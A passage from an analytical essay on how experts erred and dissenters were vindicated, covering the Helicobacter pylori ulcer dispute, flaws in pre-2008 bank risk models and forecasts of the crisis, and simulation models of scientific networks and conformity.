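Relapse was four times as common in patients who were still infected. This was much better evidence than the 1982 study, but only the drugs were assigned at random, so the patients whose infection cleared may have differed from the rest in other ways, for example by taking their tablets more regularly.

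They were also more likely to have taken bismuth. Walter Peterson argued in 1991 that bismuth might heal ulcers by protecting the mucus of the stomach, whether or not it killed bacteria. Bismuth also turns stools black, so patients could guess which treatment they were getting. Others could test these objections by clearing the infection without bismuth.

In an Austrian trial published in 1993, all patients took ranitidine, an acid-reducing drug, but only one group also took two antibiotics, amoxicillin and metronidazole. According to Thagard, duodenal ulcers came back in 85% of patients on ranitidine alone and in 2% of those who also took the antibiotics. Since both groups took ranitidine and neither took bismuth, the difference had to come from the antibiotics.

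David Graham and colleagues in Houston had already reported similar results in 1992. All 47 patients whose ulcers healed on ranitidine alone remained infected, and 95% of them had another ulcer within two years. Teams in other countries had also found that clearing the infection prevented relapse.

In February 1994 the National Institutes of Health, the main US agency for medical research, held a conference to decide how doctors should treat ulcers. Marshall, Blaser and David Graham helped to plan it, but a panel of 14 experts who had not taken sides made the decision. The panel heard 22 speakers, including sceptics, and recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who had the infection. It considered the fall in relapses the strongest evidence that the bacterium helps to cause ulcers, though it had better data for duodenal than for gastric ulcers.

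The Austrian and American trials vindicated Marshall because they did not depend on his patients or his judgement. *History of Helicobacter pylori, duodenal ulcer, gastric ulcer and gastric cancer* (Graham, 2014) describes the infection as underlying both kinds of ulcer. But supporters of the acid theory were partly right. In a Dutch trial, bismuth and two antibiotics cured 83% of patients, and adding an acid-suppressing drug raised this to 98%. About a third of gastric ulcers come from painkillers such as aspirin rather than from the bacterium.

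### Ten years from claim to consensus

The panel gave its verdict eleven years after Marshall's rejected summary and ten years after the full study appeared in *The Lancet*. Most of that time went into collecting the evidence, though popular accounts treat the delay as ostracism. Marshall's own trial began in 1985 but did not appear until 1988, because a trial of relapse has to follow patients for at least a year after they heal. Early drug combinations often failed to clear the infection, which made other trials harder to interpret. The bismuth objection appeared in 1991, the Austrian trial answered it in 1993, and the panel met the following year. Thagard calls the mid-1980s evidence for a causal link "meager" and reports that even interested gastroenterologists disliked hearing conference speakers push the claim before anyone had done the right experiments.

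Several of the scoffers also tested the idea. David Forman, a British cancer researcher, thought Marshall's claims "totally crazy" and worth disproving, but his research led him to conclude that the bacterium was a major cause of stomach cancer. Blaser became a leading expert on the bacterium. By 1989 researchers had published well over a hundred papers on its role in ulcers and gastritis. This work is hard to reconcile with the view that the profession refused to listen.

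Atwood goes further and argues that dogma and jealousy hardly hold medicine back. He thinks progress has to wait until the necessary tools and knowledge exist. He points out that in the same decades doctors accepted that microbes caused Lyme disease, Legionnaires' disease, toxic shock syndrome and AIDS. These examples show that doctors had no general prejudice against infectious causes. But these illnesses were recently recognised and had no established explanation or successful treatment, so they are a poor test of how specialists react when a microbe threatens a theory they already use. His argument also does not excuse the failure to check Palmer's samples with a silver stain, which was already in use.

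Marshall did meet some resistance. The Australian society accepted 59 other submissions but rejected one that reported a new organism in the human stomach. The association with gastritis was strong enough to deserve a hearing, even if the claim about ulcers was premature. At first Marshall could not get money for a treatment trial because he lacked convincing evidence, which he needed a trial to get. When he moved to the United States in 1986, he found doctors there more sceptical than in Australia. Thagard also criticises American and Canadian funding agencies for being slow to see the bacterium's importance.

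The delay after 1994 is harder to defend. Thagard reports that in 1996 many doctors still gave ulcer patients acid-reducing drugs instead of antibiotics, although the trials and the panel's advice had been published. Some patients learned about the new treatment from newspapers or television and had to tell their doctors. Many of these doctors did not read reports of trials and relied on newsletters and drug companies for their information, so they were not waiting for better evidence.

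### How Marshall explained his critics' error

Radomski and colleagues trace the story about Palmer mainly to Warren and Marshall's letters of 1983 and to the book on the discovery that Marshall edited in 2002. So Marshall and Warren had put at least part of this explanation on record well before their vindication. It was useful for answering anyone who asked why nobody had noticed such common bacteria before, but it did not resolve the doubts that remained once other laboratories had found them. Lamont knew that the bacteria existed but doubted the link to ulcers because so many healthy people had them, and a better stain could not have settled that doubt.

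Marshall also gave a more general explanation. Upworthy Science's *He Poisoned Himself to Find a Cure for Stomach Ulcers* quotes him as saying that, to gastroenterologists, a germ that causes ulcers "was like saying the Earth is flat". That may describe their reaction well, but they found the claim strange because it contradicted beliefs supported by evidence, and they would have found a false claim of this kind equally strange. The comparison also makes the evidence of 1983 sound much better than it was.

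His other charge was commercial interest. Tagamet and Zantac were among the most profitable drugs ever made, and a patient whose ulcer keeps coming back will keep buying them. A short course of antibiotics would end those sales. Most of the antibiotics were generic, so no company stood to gain much by paying for trials. Thagard cites a survey in which 89% of trials with drug-company support favoured the new treatment, against 61% of the others, which is good reason to think that money influences which evidence doctors see.

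Evidence that commercial interest influenced this dispute is much weaker. Thagard finds that the makers of Tagamet and Zantac "mounted no resistance" to the bacterial theory. Two drug companies, Pfizer and Gist-Brocades, helped pay for Marshall's own trial, and Gist-Brocades sold a bismuth treatment. Commercial interest may explain why few companies looked for a cure, and perhaps why some doctors were slow to hear of one. It does not explain why researchers thought acid caused ulcers, because they had believed this for decades before Tagamet and Zantac existed.

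## Financial risk models before the 2008 crisis

Commercial interest is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the experts' errors in finance than in the dispute over ulcers, where it explains little. Before 2008, many experts on bank risk worked for the banks, and many others worked for the authorities that had approved the banks' methods.

American house prices peaked in 2006 and then fell, and a growing number of people stopped paying their mortgages. In August 2007 banks became wary of lending to each other, because nobody could tell which of them would bear the losses. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the US government rescued the insurer AIG, and much of the world went into a deep recession.

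Two familiar accounts of the crisis contradict each other. According to one, nobody could have foreseen it. *No One Saw This Coming* (Bezemer, 2009) quotes Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury Secretary who helped to run Citigroup, as saying in March 2008 that "few, if any people anticipated" the meltdown. According to the other, the economist Raghuram Rajan warned the world's central bankers of the crisis and they called him a Luddite. *Last laugh for the luddite* (Chu) describes Rajan's claim to have foreseen the crisis as "unimpeachable".

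### What value at risk measures

In the 1990s banks adopted *value at risk* to sum up the danger of thousands of loans, bonds and contracts in a single amount of money. A bank chooses a period, such as one day, and a confidence level, such as 99%. Its value at risk is the smallest loss that it has no more than a 1% chance of exceeding. With L for the loss and α for the confidence level:

VaR(α) = the smallest x for which P(L > x) ≤ 1 − α

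A bank whose daily value at risk at 99% is $1 million should expect to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. By 2001 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking rules, already let banks use value-at-risk models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses. Capital is the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders suffer. That year the committee proposed new rules, known as Basel II, that would rely much more on the banks' own models.

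Seven researchers, most of them at the London School of Economics, sent the committee a critical reply, *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001). They pointed out that value at risk marks where the worst 1% of outcomes begins but doesn't measure how large the losses beyond that point could be. If an asset's value at risk is $1 million, its largest possible loss might be $1.1 million or $100 million. A bank can legally use options to shift its losses beyond that point, where they don't affect the measure.

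The figures can also mislead when a bank adds them up. Suppose a loan has a 0.9% chance of losing $100,000 and otherwise loses nothing. Its value at risk at 99% is zero, because the chance of any loss is below 1%. A bank with two such independent loans has a 1.8% chance of at least one default, so the value at risk of the pair is $100,000. Adding the two separate figures would give zero, and someone relying on that sum would conclude that the bank could not lose anything.

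Daníelsson and colleagues found other defects. The regulators wanted banks to hold capital against a loss that occurs two or three times a year, although system-wide banking crises are far rarer. Most banks calculated the ten-day figure that the rules required by multiplying a one-day figure by the square root of ten, which is correct only if returns follow a bell curve and markets are equally volatile every day. Banks usually estimated the models from about one year of data. Standard methods could give answers that differed about fivefold.

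### How a pool of mortgages became a safe bond

Banks used value at risk for their whole portfolios. Mortgage securities needed a separate calculation because their safety depended on how many borrowers would default at the same time.

A bank that has made many loans can sell claims on the repayments, called *tranches*, which absorb losses in a fixed order. The lowest tranche loses money as soon as any borrower defaults, so it pays the highest interest. Each higher tranche loses money only after losses have used up the one below it. A bank can therefore make some very safe bonds out of fairly risky loans, provided that the loans do not all default at the same time.

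Take a tranche that first loses money at the 11th default, and suppose that each loan has a 5% chance of defaulting during the year. If the defaults are independent of each other, the chance of 11 or more among 100 loans is:

P(11 or more) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 11 to 100 ≈ 1.1%

Now suppose that the default rate is 3% in nine years out of ten and 23% in the tenth. The average is still 5% (0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23%). The pool almost always reaches 11 defaults in the bad year and almost never does in the others, so the chance of reaching 11 rises to about 10%. An analyst who knew the average default rate exactly could still misjudge this tranche's risk by a factor of nine. This error requires only a weak correlation between the defaults of any two loans, about 0.08 in this case.

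In 2000 David Li, a mathematician working in finance, published a convenient way to calculate such risks, the *Gaussian copula*. In its simplest form, each borrower i has a score made of two parts:

score = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

M is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and Zᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a bell curve. A borrower defaults if the score falls below a cut-off, which the analyst sets to give the right average default rate. A single number, the correlation ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how often borrowers default together. The table shows the results for a very large pool in which 5% of loans default on average.

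| Correlation ρ | Chance that over 10% default | Chance that over 20% default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.8% | 0.01% |
| 0.10 | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | 13.2% | 2.3% |
| 0.30 | 14.8% | 4.3% |

A tranche that loses money only when over 20% of the loans default is about two hundred times as likely to do so at a correlation of 0.20 as at 0.05. An analyst could hardly have chosen between these values from American mortgage records, because house prices had not fallen nationwide since the 1930s and the recent data came only from good years. The formula also cannot fit every pattern of defaults. In the example with one bad year in ten, over 20% of the loans in a large pool default in 10% of years, but no value of the correlation makes the formula give a probability much above 8%.

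Rating agencies turned such probabilities into letter grades, from AAA downwards. They relied on the copula mainly for *collateralised debt obligations* (CDOs), which bankers made by combining middle tranches from many mortgage pools and dividing the new pool into tranches. The middle tranches came from different lenders and regions, so they looked diverse, but a national fall in house prices would damage all of them.

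The ratings turned out to be extremely inaccurate. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Standard & Poor's had estimated a 0.12% chance that an AAA-rated CDO would default within five years, but about 28% of them defaulted.

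The formula was only part of the problem, since a better one would not have helped if analysts were willing to override it. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang examined 916 CDOs and found that one leading agency had often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its main model supported. The CDOs with the biggest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. The banks that created the securities also paid for the ratings, so an agency that refused to make such adjustments could lose their business.

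### Warnings about the models

Daníelsson and colleagues worried most that the new rules would make the whole banking system more prone to crises. They argued that risk models treated markets like the weather, which is unaffected by forecasts. But banks buy and sell in response to risk forecasts, and their trades move prices. In calm times these trades roughly cancel out. In a crisis, banks with similar models all try to sell the same assets. Prices then fall further, measured risk rises, and the rules oblige the banks to sell even more.

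This had already happened on a smaller scale. In the summer of 1998 many banks and investment funds had borrowed yen cheaply to buy dollar assets. Russia's default that August weakened the dollar, and they all tried to exit the trade. In October the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days. Daníelsson and colleagues also cited simulations in which limits based on value at risk caused a market collapse that did not occur without them, because the limits stopped bolder firms from buying when cautious ones had to sell. The simulated results depended on the assumptions used, but together with the yen episode they were a reasonable basis for concern.

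They identified a specific fault seven years before Lehman failed. Although they also criticised credit ratings, public disclosure of banks' positions and the plan to require capital against fraud and computer failures, they correctly singled out the most serious problem.

In August 2007 several large funds that traded shares by computer lost heavily within a few days. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, said that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves" several days in a row. On a bell curve, one such day should occur about once in 10¹³⁵ years, and the universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old. A wrong model is far more likely than such bad luck. The funds held shares, although people often quote Viniar's remark as evidence against the mortgage models. The usual explanation for the losses, which Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo proposed that September, is that many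 funds held similar positions and one of them began to sell, which forced others to follow. That is much closer to the fault described in the 2001 response than to an error about mortgages.

The crisis did not really test the forecast about Basel II itself. *Procyclicality and volatility in the financial system* (Taylor and Goodhart, 2004) warned again that the new rules might amplify booms and busts, but gave the end of 2006 as their starting date. Rules that had barely come into force can't have done much to cause the losses of 2007. But banks already used value at risk for trading, and from 2004 the largest American investment banks could calculate their capital with their own models.

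The 2001 response attacked the foundations of the rules when they were still a proposal, although Wood, in *Basel II backlash*, wrote during the turmoil that critics had mostly attacked technical details until then and were only now attacking the foundations. In 2016 the Basel Committee replaced value at risk for trading losses with *expected shortfall*, the average loss on days when losses exceed the cut-off. The regulators thus accepted the statistical criticism, but Embrechts, Puccetti and colleagues had found in *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* (2014) that small changes to a model could still greatly change how much risk a bank reported.

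Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, had attacked value at risk since 1997. In *Fooled by Randomness* (2001) and *The Black Swan* (2007), he argued that nobody can estimate the chance of a very rare event from a short record. If each trading day has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, a one-year record of 250 days has a 78% chance of containing no disasters (0.999²⁵⁰). Philippe Jorion, who wrote a standard textbook on value at risk, replied in 1997 that an imprecise measure was better than none. Taleb thought it was worse than none, because people take bigger risks when they believe they have measured them.

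Taleb's criticism was correct and anyone could check it, but it applied to every market at every date. A reader in 2006 could not have used it to tell that American mortgages were more dangerous than, for example, loans to airlines. Taleb came closest to a testable forecast in *The Black Swan* (2007), where he compared the position of Fannie Mae, a huge government-backed mortgage company, to sitting on dynamite. The government took over Fannie Mae the following year.

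### Rajan at Jackson Hole

In August 2005, the annual meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, looked back on Alan Greenspan's 18 years as head of the US Federal Reserve. Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan 2005) there. He wrote that his main concern was incentives.

Rajan explained that bankers in the 1950s and 1960s earned a largely fixed salary and had little reason to gamble. Modern fund managers earn more when returns are high, and good returns attract new investors. Bad returns cost them less, because dissatisfied investors are slow to leave. Managers therefore gain from taking risks, especially those that investors cannot see. The easiest risks to hide are ones that pay a steady income for years and very rarely cause an enormous loss. Rajan's example was an insurance company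 that sells guarantees against other firms' defaults. It collects premiums every year and appears to perform very well until the firms default.

Managers also gain from copying each other, since nobody dismisses a manager for losses that all his rivals share. Copying pushes prices away from their proper level, which makes a sudden fall more likely. Low interest rates make these problems worse, because a manager who has promised a particular return can no longer earn it safely. Rajan added that investments which seem unrelated in normal times can all fall together in a crisis, and he warned in a footnote that ratings of CDOs might be misleading.

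He thought that financial innovation had on balance made the world much better off, but that it might also have created a greater "(albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown". He gave no date and did not single out American mortgages as the likely source. Chu's word "unimpeachable" fits the warning only if it is read as the modest claim it was.

In the official reply, *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, Federal Reserve governor Donald Kohn (2005) defended what he called the Greenspan doctrine, the view that new financial products let banks spread their risks and so make the system more resilient. As evidence, he noted that banks had kept lending between 2001 and 2003 despite a steep fall in share prices and many corporate defaults, and that output and inflation had been unusually steady for twenty years. He added that Japan, the industrial country that had suffered most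 from financial trouble, still relied on old-fashioned banks. He also expected employers and experienced investors to insist on pay contracts that protected them.

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, was ruder, calling the paper's "slightly Luddite premise" "largely misguided", according to the conference record (Kansas City Fed, 2005). Salon's *Yet another doomsayer gets his day in the sun* (2009) presents the occasion as an attack on an unpopular prophet.

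But one of the invited speakers took Rajan's side. In a commentary with the same title as Rajan's paper, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, Shin (2005) compared the banks to the crowd on London's Millennium Bridge, which began to shake violently on its opening day in June 2000. Thousands of people walking at random should not push a bridge sideways, because their steps cancel out. But when the bridge moved slightly, everyone adjusted their balance at the same moment, which made it move more. Engineers later found no sign of trouble until about 160 people were on the bridge. Shin had also signed the 2001 response, so he was hardly a neutral judge, but nobody had silenced him.

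Shin's comparison shows a weakness in Kohn's evidence. Steady growth and calm markets were about equally likely whether the system was resilient or was approaching a threshold it had not yet reached, so by Bayes' rule they should not have changed anyone's mind much. Anyone at the 2005 conference could have noticed this, because Shin had just explained it. The years 2001 to 2003 were better evidence for Kohn, since the system had survived a real shock, but people had lost money then mainly on shares, which they had seldom bought with borrowed money.

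Much of what Rajan described happened. AIG had sold guarantees on CDOs and could not pay when the CDOs fell in value. The government committed more than $180 billion to AIG, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Rajan had recalled that some money market funds, which savers treat as being as safe as cash, nearly failed to repay investors in full in 1994. In September 2008, one of the largest funds failed to repay its investors in full, and savers rushed to withdraw from the others.

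Rajan's explanation that pay was to blame has had less support. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz tested it in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011) and found that banks whose chief executives had large stakes in their own bank's shares did no better in the crisis than other banks, and perhaps did worse. The executives did not sell their shares beforehand, and many lost fortunes. These findings count against Rajan's suggestion that managers should have more of their own money at risk. They do not rule out his explanation for the traders below them, who received bonuses in the good years and kept them.

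Incentives alone also do not easily explain where the losses fell. Rajan expected banks to keep the riskiest slices of what they sold, but some of the largest losses came from the supposedly safest slices, of which Citigroup held about $43 billion. Its former chief executive, Charles Prince, told the commission that $40 billion of AAA-rated paper would not have attracted his attention. He had good reason to plead ignorance, but if he was telling the truth, he trusted the ratings and was not knowingly taking reckless risks with other people's money. Bad incentives at the rating agencies and bad models at the banks could both contribute to such a mistake.

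Rajan's broader concern quickly became respectable. DeLong (2009), in *Sympathy for Greenspan?*, reports that nearly everyone in his circles agreed the authorities had been wrong to let lightly regulated lenders expand their borrowing and pay schemes as they did.

### Warnings about credit and house prices

At Jackson Hole in 2003, Claudio Borio and William White of the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, argued that low inflation and freely operating financial markets could allow dangerous booms in credit and property to develop while everything else looked stable. They said others missed the danger because lenders judge risk by recent prices and defaults, so measured risk is lowest near the top of a boom, when the real danger is highest. Daníelsson and colleagues had similarly argued in 2001 that banks would hold too little capital at the top of a boom and too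 much in a slump.

Borio and White wanted central banks to watch for rapid growth in both credit and asset prices, and to act against it if necessary. Most central bankers answered that they could not reliably recognise a bubble. The Levy Economics Institute's *Why some economists could see the crisis coming* reports that policymakers gave the same reason for leaving debts and balance sheets out of their models. The difficulty mattered because raising interest rates against an imaginary bubble puts people out of work needlessly. But it was an argument about how to respond, and central banks could have admitted that the danger was growing without raising rates.

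Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale, warned in the 2005 edition of his book *Irrational Exuberance* that further rises in share and house prices could lead to larger falls and possibly a worldwide recession. He did not call this inevitable, but he thought the risk was much more serious than people generally admitted. In August 2006, according to Bezemer, he and Karl Case wrote of a "significant risk of a very bad period", with foreclosures, trouble in financial markets and perhaps a recession. American house prices then fell about 27% by early 2012, as measured by the index Case and Shiller had created.

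Shiller's argument was mainly about house prices themselves, which he found were far out of line with their own long history. To explain why others were comfortable with these prices, he said that enthusiasm spreads from person to person. That explanation was much weaker than his argument about prices, because it would fit any boom, including a justified one.

Greenspan had considered the possibility that house prices would fall. Katz quotes his 2005 testimony to Congress that lower prices "likely would not have substantial macroeconomic implications", because nationwide banks and the sale of mortgages to investors had spread the risk. He was wrong about where the risk had gone. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that by one measure the five big investment banks had up to $40 of assets for every dollar of capital, so a fall of less than 3% in the value of those assets could wipe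 out a bank's capital. A fall in house prices would not have caused a banking crisis by itself. To foresee the crisis, someone needed to know that houses were overpriced, for which Shiller had good evidence, and that banks still held much of the risk and had financed it with borrowed money, which Rajan had reasons to suspect.

### Who counts as having foreseen it

Thousands of people comment on the economy, and at any time some of them are predicting disaster. Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, compared them to a stopped clock, which is right twice a day. To separate foresight from luck, he searched for forecasters who met four conditions:

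1. They explained how they had reached their conclusion.
2. They predicted a recession as well as a fall in property prices, and explained the link between them.
3. They made the prediction themselves, in public.
4. They attached some date to it.

Twelve people met the conditions, including Shiller, Nouriel Roubini of New York University and the Australian economist Steve Keen. Rajan, Taleb, Borio, White and Daníelsson are not in his list. The second and fourth conditions favour people who forecast a housing slump, and showing that a risk model is broken is not such a forecast.

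Bezemer answers the stopped-clock objection by arguing that lucky guessers would have had many different reasons, whereas the twelve people he studied shared a way of thinking. They followed debts, credit and the balance sheets of households and firms, which the standard forecasting models mostly left out. That omission explains how official forecasters could miss a coming crisis, and anyone could have checked the models for it before 2007. But Bezemer found the shared outlook by studying people he had already chosen for being right. To test it, he would also need to count the people with the same outlook who predicted crises that never came.

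His date condition was also generous, as the later results for four of the twelve show.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kurt Richebächer, 2001 | Housing bubble bursts in the "foreseeable future", with a deep US recession | Prices rose for about five more years; recession began in December 2007 |
| Fred Harrison, 2005 | British property market turns in late 2007 or early 2008 | Prices peaked in autumn 2007 |
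| Roubini, 2005 | Real US house prices fall at least 30% within three years | They fell about 35%, but over roughly six years |
| Keen, 2006 | Australian recession, perhaps already under way | Australia avoided a recession and grew in 2009 |

Harrison's forecast was remarkably good. Richebächer, who wrote an investment newsletter, seems more like someone who repeated a warning until it came true, since a reader who sold his house in 2001 would have regretted it for years. Bezemer counted Keen as a success in June 2009, when the official forecast was that the Australian economy would shrink that year, but it did not shrink. Fabius Maximus' *Looking back at claims to have predicted the Great Recession* (2014) notes that Keen has often claimed to have raised the alarm and links to Bezemer's own work as evidence. Keen was right that a serious financial crisis was approaching, but he was wrong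 about Australia, the country he knew best.

Another of the twelve, the investor Eric Janszen, predicted in December 2007 that American shares would fall by about 40%, as Japanese shares had in 1990, and they did over the next year. But when he made this prediction, house prices had already been falling for more than a year and the credit markets had seized up, so he deserves less credit than someone who made it in 2005.

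### Was there a consensus?

The professors who rejected Semmelweis and the gastroenterologists who doubted Marshall were the recognized experts of their time. In finance, it is much less clear who the recognized experts were. Daníelsson and colleagues, who included well-known specialists in risk measurement, complained that the Basel Committee had ignored better methods that already existed. On the narrow question of whether value at risk captures extreme losses, the people with the most relevant training were on the dissenters' side, so a reader who deferred to them in 2001 would have distrusted the banks' models.

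The other critics were hardly outsiders either. Rajan worked at the IMF, Borio and White advised central banks, and Shiller was among the best-known economists in America. The IMF published concerns like Rajan's, but it also published the opposite view while he was its chief economist. According to Bezemer, a 2006 IMF report found "little evidence" that a likely correction in house prices would lead to a systemic crisis.

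Rajan later argued that academics had studied all the ingredients of the crisis in detail, including cash shortages at banks and bankers who expect a government rescue. The blog post *the wrongness of raghuram rajan* (2011) accepts this but objects that the economists who advised governments did not base their advice on the models from that research. In *A Conversation on New Economic Thinking*, Larry Summers similarly said that older writers such as Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger had explained much of what happened, and that economists had forgotten a fair amount of it and been distracted by much else. Both men had reputations to protect by then, but the older books and the 2001 response predate the crisis, so the knowledge was available to anyone who looked for it.

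The firm agreement was among bank managers, rating agencies and regulators, and it was partly about policy. A bank whose model showed less risk could hold less capital and earn more on it. An agency that gave good ratings won more business. Regulators had spent years negotiating the rules, and Kohn was defending his own chairman's record at a conference in the chairman's honour. People who compare this case with the dispute over AI risk often have such interests in mind. These interests are a reason to trust the experts' verdict less, but knowing about them doesn't show what was wrong with the models, and Kohn's figures on growth and lending were accurate whatever his motives.

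## Which of the experts' errors could have been named in advance

The table lists the main explanations of why the experts were wrong in the four cases, with the date when someone put each on record.

| Case | The experts' error | Who named it, and when | Type | Timing | Does later history bear it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childbed fever | They blamed the atmosphere for the winter peak in deaths, although the students' timetable also changed with the season | Semmelweis, 1861 | Specific fault | Stated at the time | Partly |
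| Childbed fever | They were incompetent or protecting their reputations | Semmelweis, early 1860s | General explanation | Stated at the time | Hardly |
| Childbed fever | They defined diseases by symptoms, so a single cause seemed impossible | Carter, 1980s | Specific fault | Known only later | Yes, for the disputes of the 1860s |
| Continental drift | They let whole continents sink, although continental rock floats | Wegener, by the 1920s | Specific fault | Stated at the time | Yes, but it does not explain Jeffreys |
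| Continental drift | American surveyors mistook a convenient model of the crust for a fact | Oreskes, 1999 | Specific fault | Available at the time | Partly, for Americans |
| Ulcers | Palmer used a stain that hides the bacteria | Warren and Marshall, from 1983 | Specific fault | Available from 1954, at least partly stated in 1983 | Yes for Palmer's result, no for the earlier loss of interest |
| Ulcers | Drug companies profited from the acid theory | Marshall, by 2002 | General explanation | Available at the time | Hardly |
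| Bank risk | The models ignored how banks' own selling moves prices | Daníelsson and colleagues, 2001 | Specific fault | Stated at the time | Yes, most clearly for August 2007 |
| Bank risk | Lenders judged risk by recent, calm years | Borio and White, 2003 | Specific fault | Stated at the time | Yes |
| Bank risk | Pay rewarded managers for taking hidden risks | Rajan, 2005 | General explanation | Stated at the time | Partly |

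In all four cases, someone put a specific fault on record before the dissenters were vindicated. But outside finance, the most careful experts had other reasons to remain unconvinced. An obstetrician could accept everything Semmelweis wrote about timetables and still believe that childbed fever had thirty causes. Jeffreys's calculations did not depend on sunken continents. Lamont knew that the stomach bacteria existed, regardless of what Palmer's stain had hidden.

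These doubters mostly lacked evidence that nobody had yet collected, such as a survey of the sea floor or a trial that followed ulcer patients for a year. A contemporary could have noticed that the evidence was missing, as Wegener did in 1920, but missing evidence does not favour the dissenter.

### Right about the subject, vague about the experts

Vindicated dissenters may understand their subject much better than they understand their opponents. Semmelweis is the clearest example. He was right that hands carried the disease, but most of his explanations of the resistance were insults. Marshall fits the description only partly. He and Warren were right about the stain, but his remarks about dogma and profits explain little.

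Wegener is an exception. He complained that biologists and geophysicists each used only evidence from their own field, and that complaint was accurate and easy to check. He identified this mistake even though he was badly wrong about the forces that move continents and about how fast Greenland was moving.

The financial critics differed in how well they explained the experts' error. Rajan was right that a rare disaster had become possible, but the evidence for his explanation, managers' pay, is mixed. Shiller was right about house prices but vague about why others accepted them. Daníelsson and colleagues were right about both the danger and why others missed it. They criticized value at risk, a method of measuring risk that ignores the size of the worst losses, and the same flaw explains why a banker who relied on the method would feel safe. Marshall needed a separate explanation, because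 proving that bacteria cause ulcers does not explain why gastroenterologists blamed acid.

With this many exceptions, the generalisation is not much use as a rule. It works better for general explanations alone. None of the three in the table has held up well, while every specific fault was at least partly real. (This comparison flatters the specific faults, because historians seldom record the ones that turned out to be harmless.)

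### Explanations written afterwards

The dissenters may also have written the famous explanations only after they were vindicated. The ulcer case fits this best, because the fullest version of the Palmer story appeared eight years after the expert panel endorsed antibiotics. But the story began in the letters of 1983, so not all of it was written in hindsight.

Semmelweis and Wegener both died before they were vindicated, so other people wrote the popular explanations of why experts had rejected their ideas. Historians have since revised the claims that doctors rejected Semmelweis out of wounded vanity and that geologists rejected continental drift only because it lacked a mechanism.

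Finance is again the exception. The critics' best explanation dates from 2001, before the crisis. Robert Rubin of Citigroup, who was not one of the critics, said afterwards that hardly anyone had seen the crisis coming. People who were wrong also have a motive to rewrite the record, though they tend to prefer explanations that blame nobody.

### Zollman's model

Haste and conformity are difficult to test in a single case, because nobody can rerun the 1850s with more independent professors. Some philosophers of science have therefore turned to simulations. Kevin Zollman's is one of the most influential. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, describe it with a group of clinicians who choose between two drugs:

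1. Drug A works half of the time, and everyone knows this. Drug B is new and works either slightly more often or slightly less often. It is in fact better.
2. Each clinician starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. She prescribes B if this is above 50%, and A if it is below.
3. She treats a batch of patients and counts the successes.
4. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with, and revises her belief by Bayes' rule.
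5. Everyone chooses again. The rounds continue until all of them use A or all are almost certain that B is better.

Only patients who receive B provide evidence about B. If every clinician gives it up, the evidence stops and nobody ever discovers the mistake.

Suppose B works either 55% or 45% of the time, and a clinician is 60% sure that it is the better drug. She gives it to ten patients and it works for three. Bayes' rule multiplies her initial odds of 1.5 by (0.45/0.55)⁴, or about 0.45, which lowers her belief to 40%, so she goes back to A. A drug that works 55% of the time does this badly in about one batch in ten. Any colleague who started out less than 69% sure and sees only this batch would also give up B.

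Contact between researchers can make a group more likely to reach the wrong conclusion. Zollman compared groups in which every agent saw everyone's results with groups arranged in a ring, where each agent saw only the results of two neighbours. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but settled on the worse option more often. In a ring, an unlucky batch of results for the better option discourages only a few agents, and the others keep using it long enough to show that it is better. Zollman found that stubborn initial beliefs can protect a group in the same way.

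The result depends heavily on the success rates chosen. Zollman used 0.501 for B and 0.5 for A, a difference that is very hard to detect. If 1,000 patients take a drug with a success rate of 0.501, there is about a 46% chance that it works for fewer than 500 of them. With a rate of 0.55, the chance is roughly 1 in 1,500.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with rates for B from 0.501 to 0.7, groups of 4 to 100 agents and batches of up to 6,000 trials. Isolation helped only when the group was small, the batches were small and the two options were nearly equal. Otherwise it slowed everyone down. In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, Dunja Šešelja and Daniel Frey changed Zollman's assumptions about what counts as success, how scientists interact and how they choose a theory to work on. They found that the effect of contact then depended strongly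 on the context.

### The pressure to conform

Zollman's agents care only about which option works. Weatherall and O'Connor (2023), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, gave similar agents a second motive, which is to do what their neighbours did in the previous round:

expected payoff of A = k × (a − b) + estimated success rate of A

Here a is the number of neighbours who chose A, b is the number who chose B, and k is the strength of the wish to conform. The formula for B is the same with a and b swapped.

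In one set of simulations, ten agents on random networks chose between two options with success rates of 0.5 and 0.55, and each agent ran five trials per round. When k was 0.0005, the whole group ended up using the better option in 96% of runs. When k was 0.1, the whole group ended up using the better option in only 55% of runs and the worse one in 44%, and the group split in 1%.

A k of 0.1 is very strong pressure to conform. A majority of one neighbour for A adds 2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 to A's payoff advantage, four times the real difference between the options. A majority of five adds 1.0, the largest possible difference between two success rates. At this level, a group choosing between two options is close to tossing a coin. Groups do worse with more options. With five options and a k of 0.5, the agents settled on the best one in 19% of runs, compared with more than 88% without pressure to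 conform.

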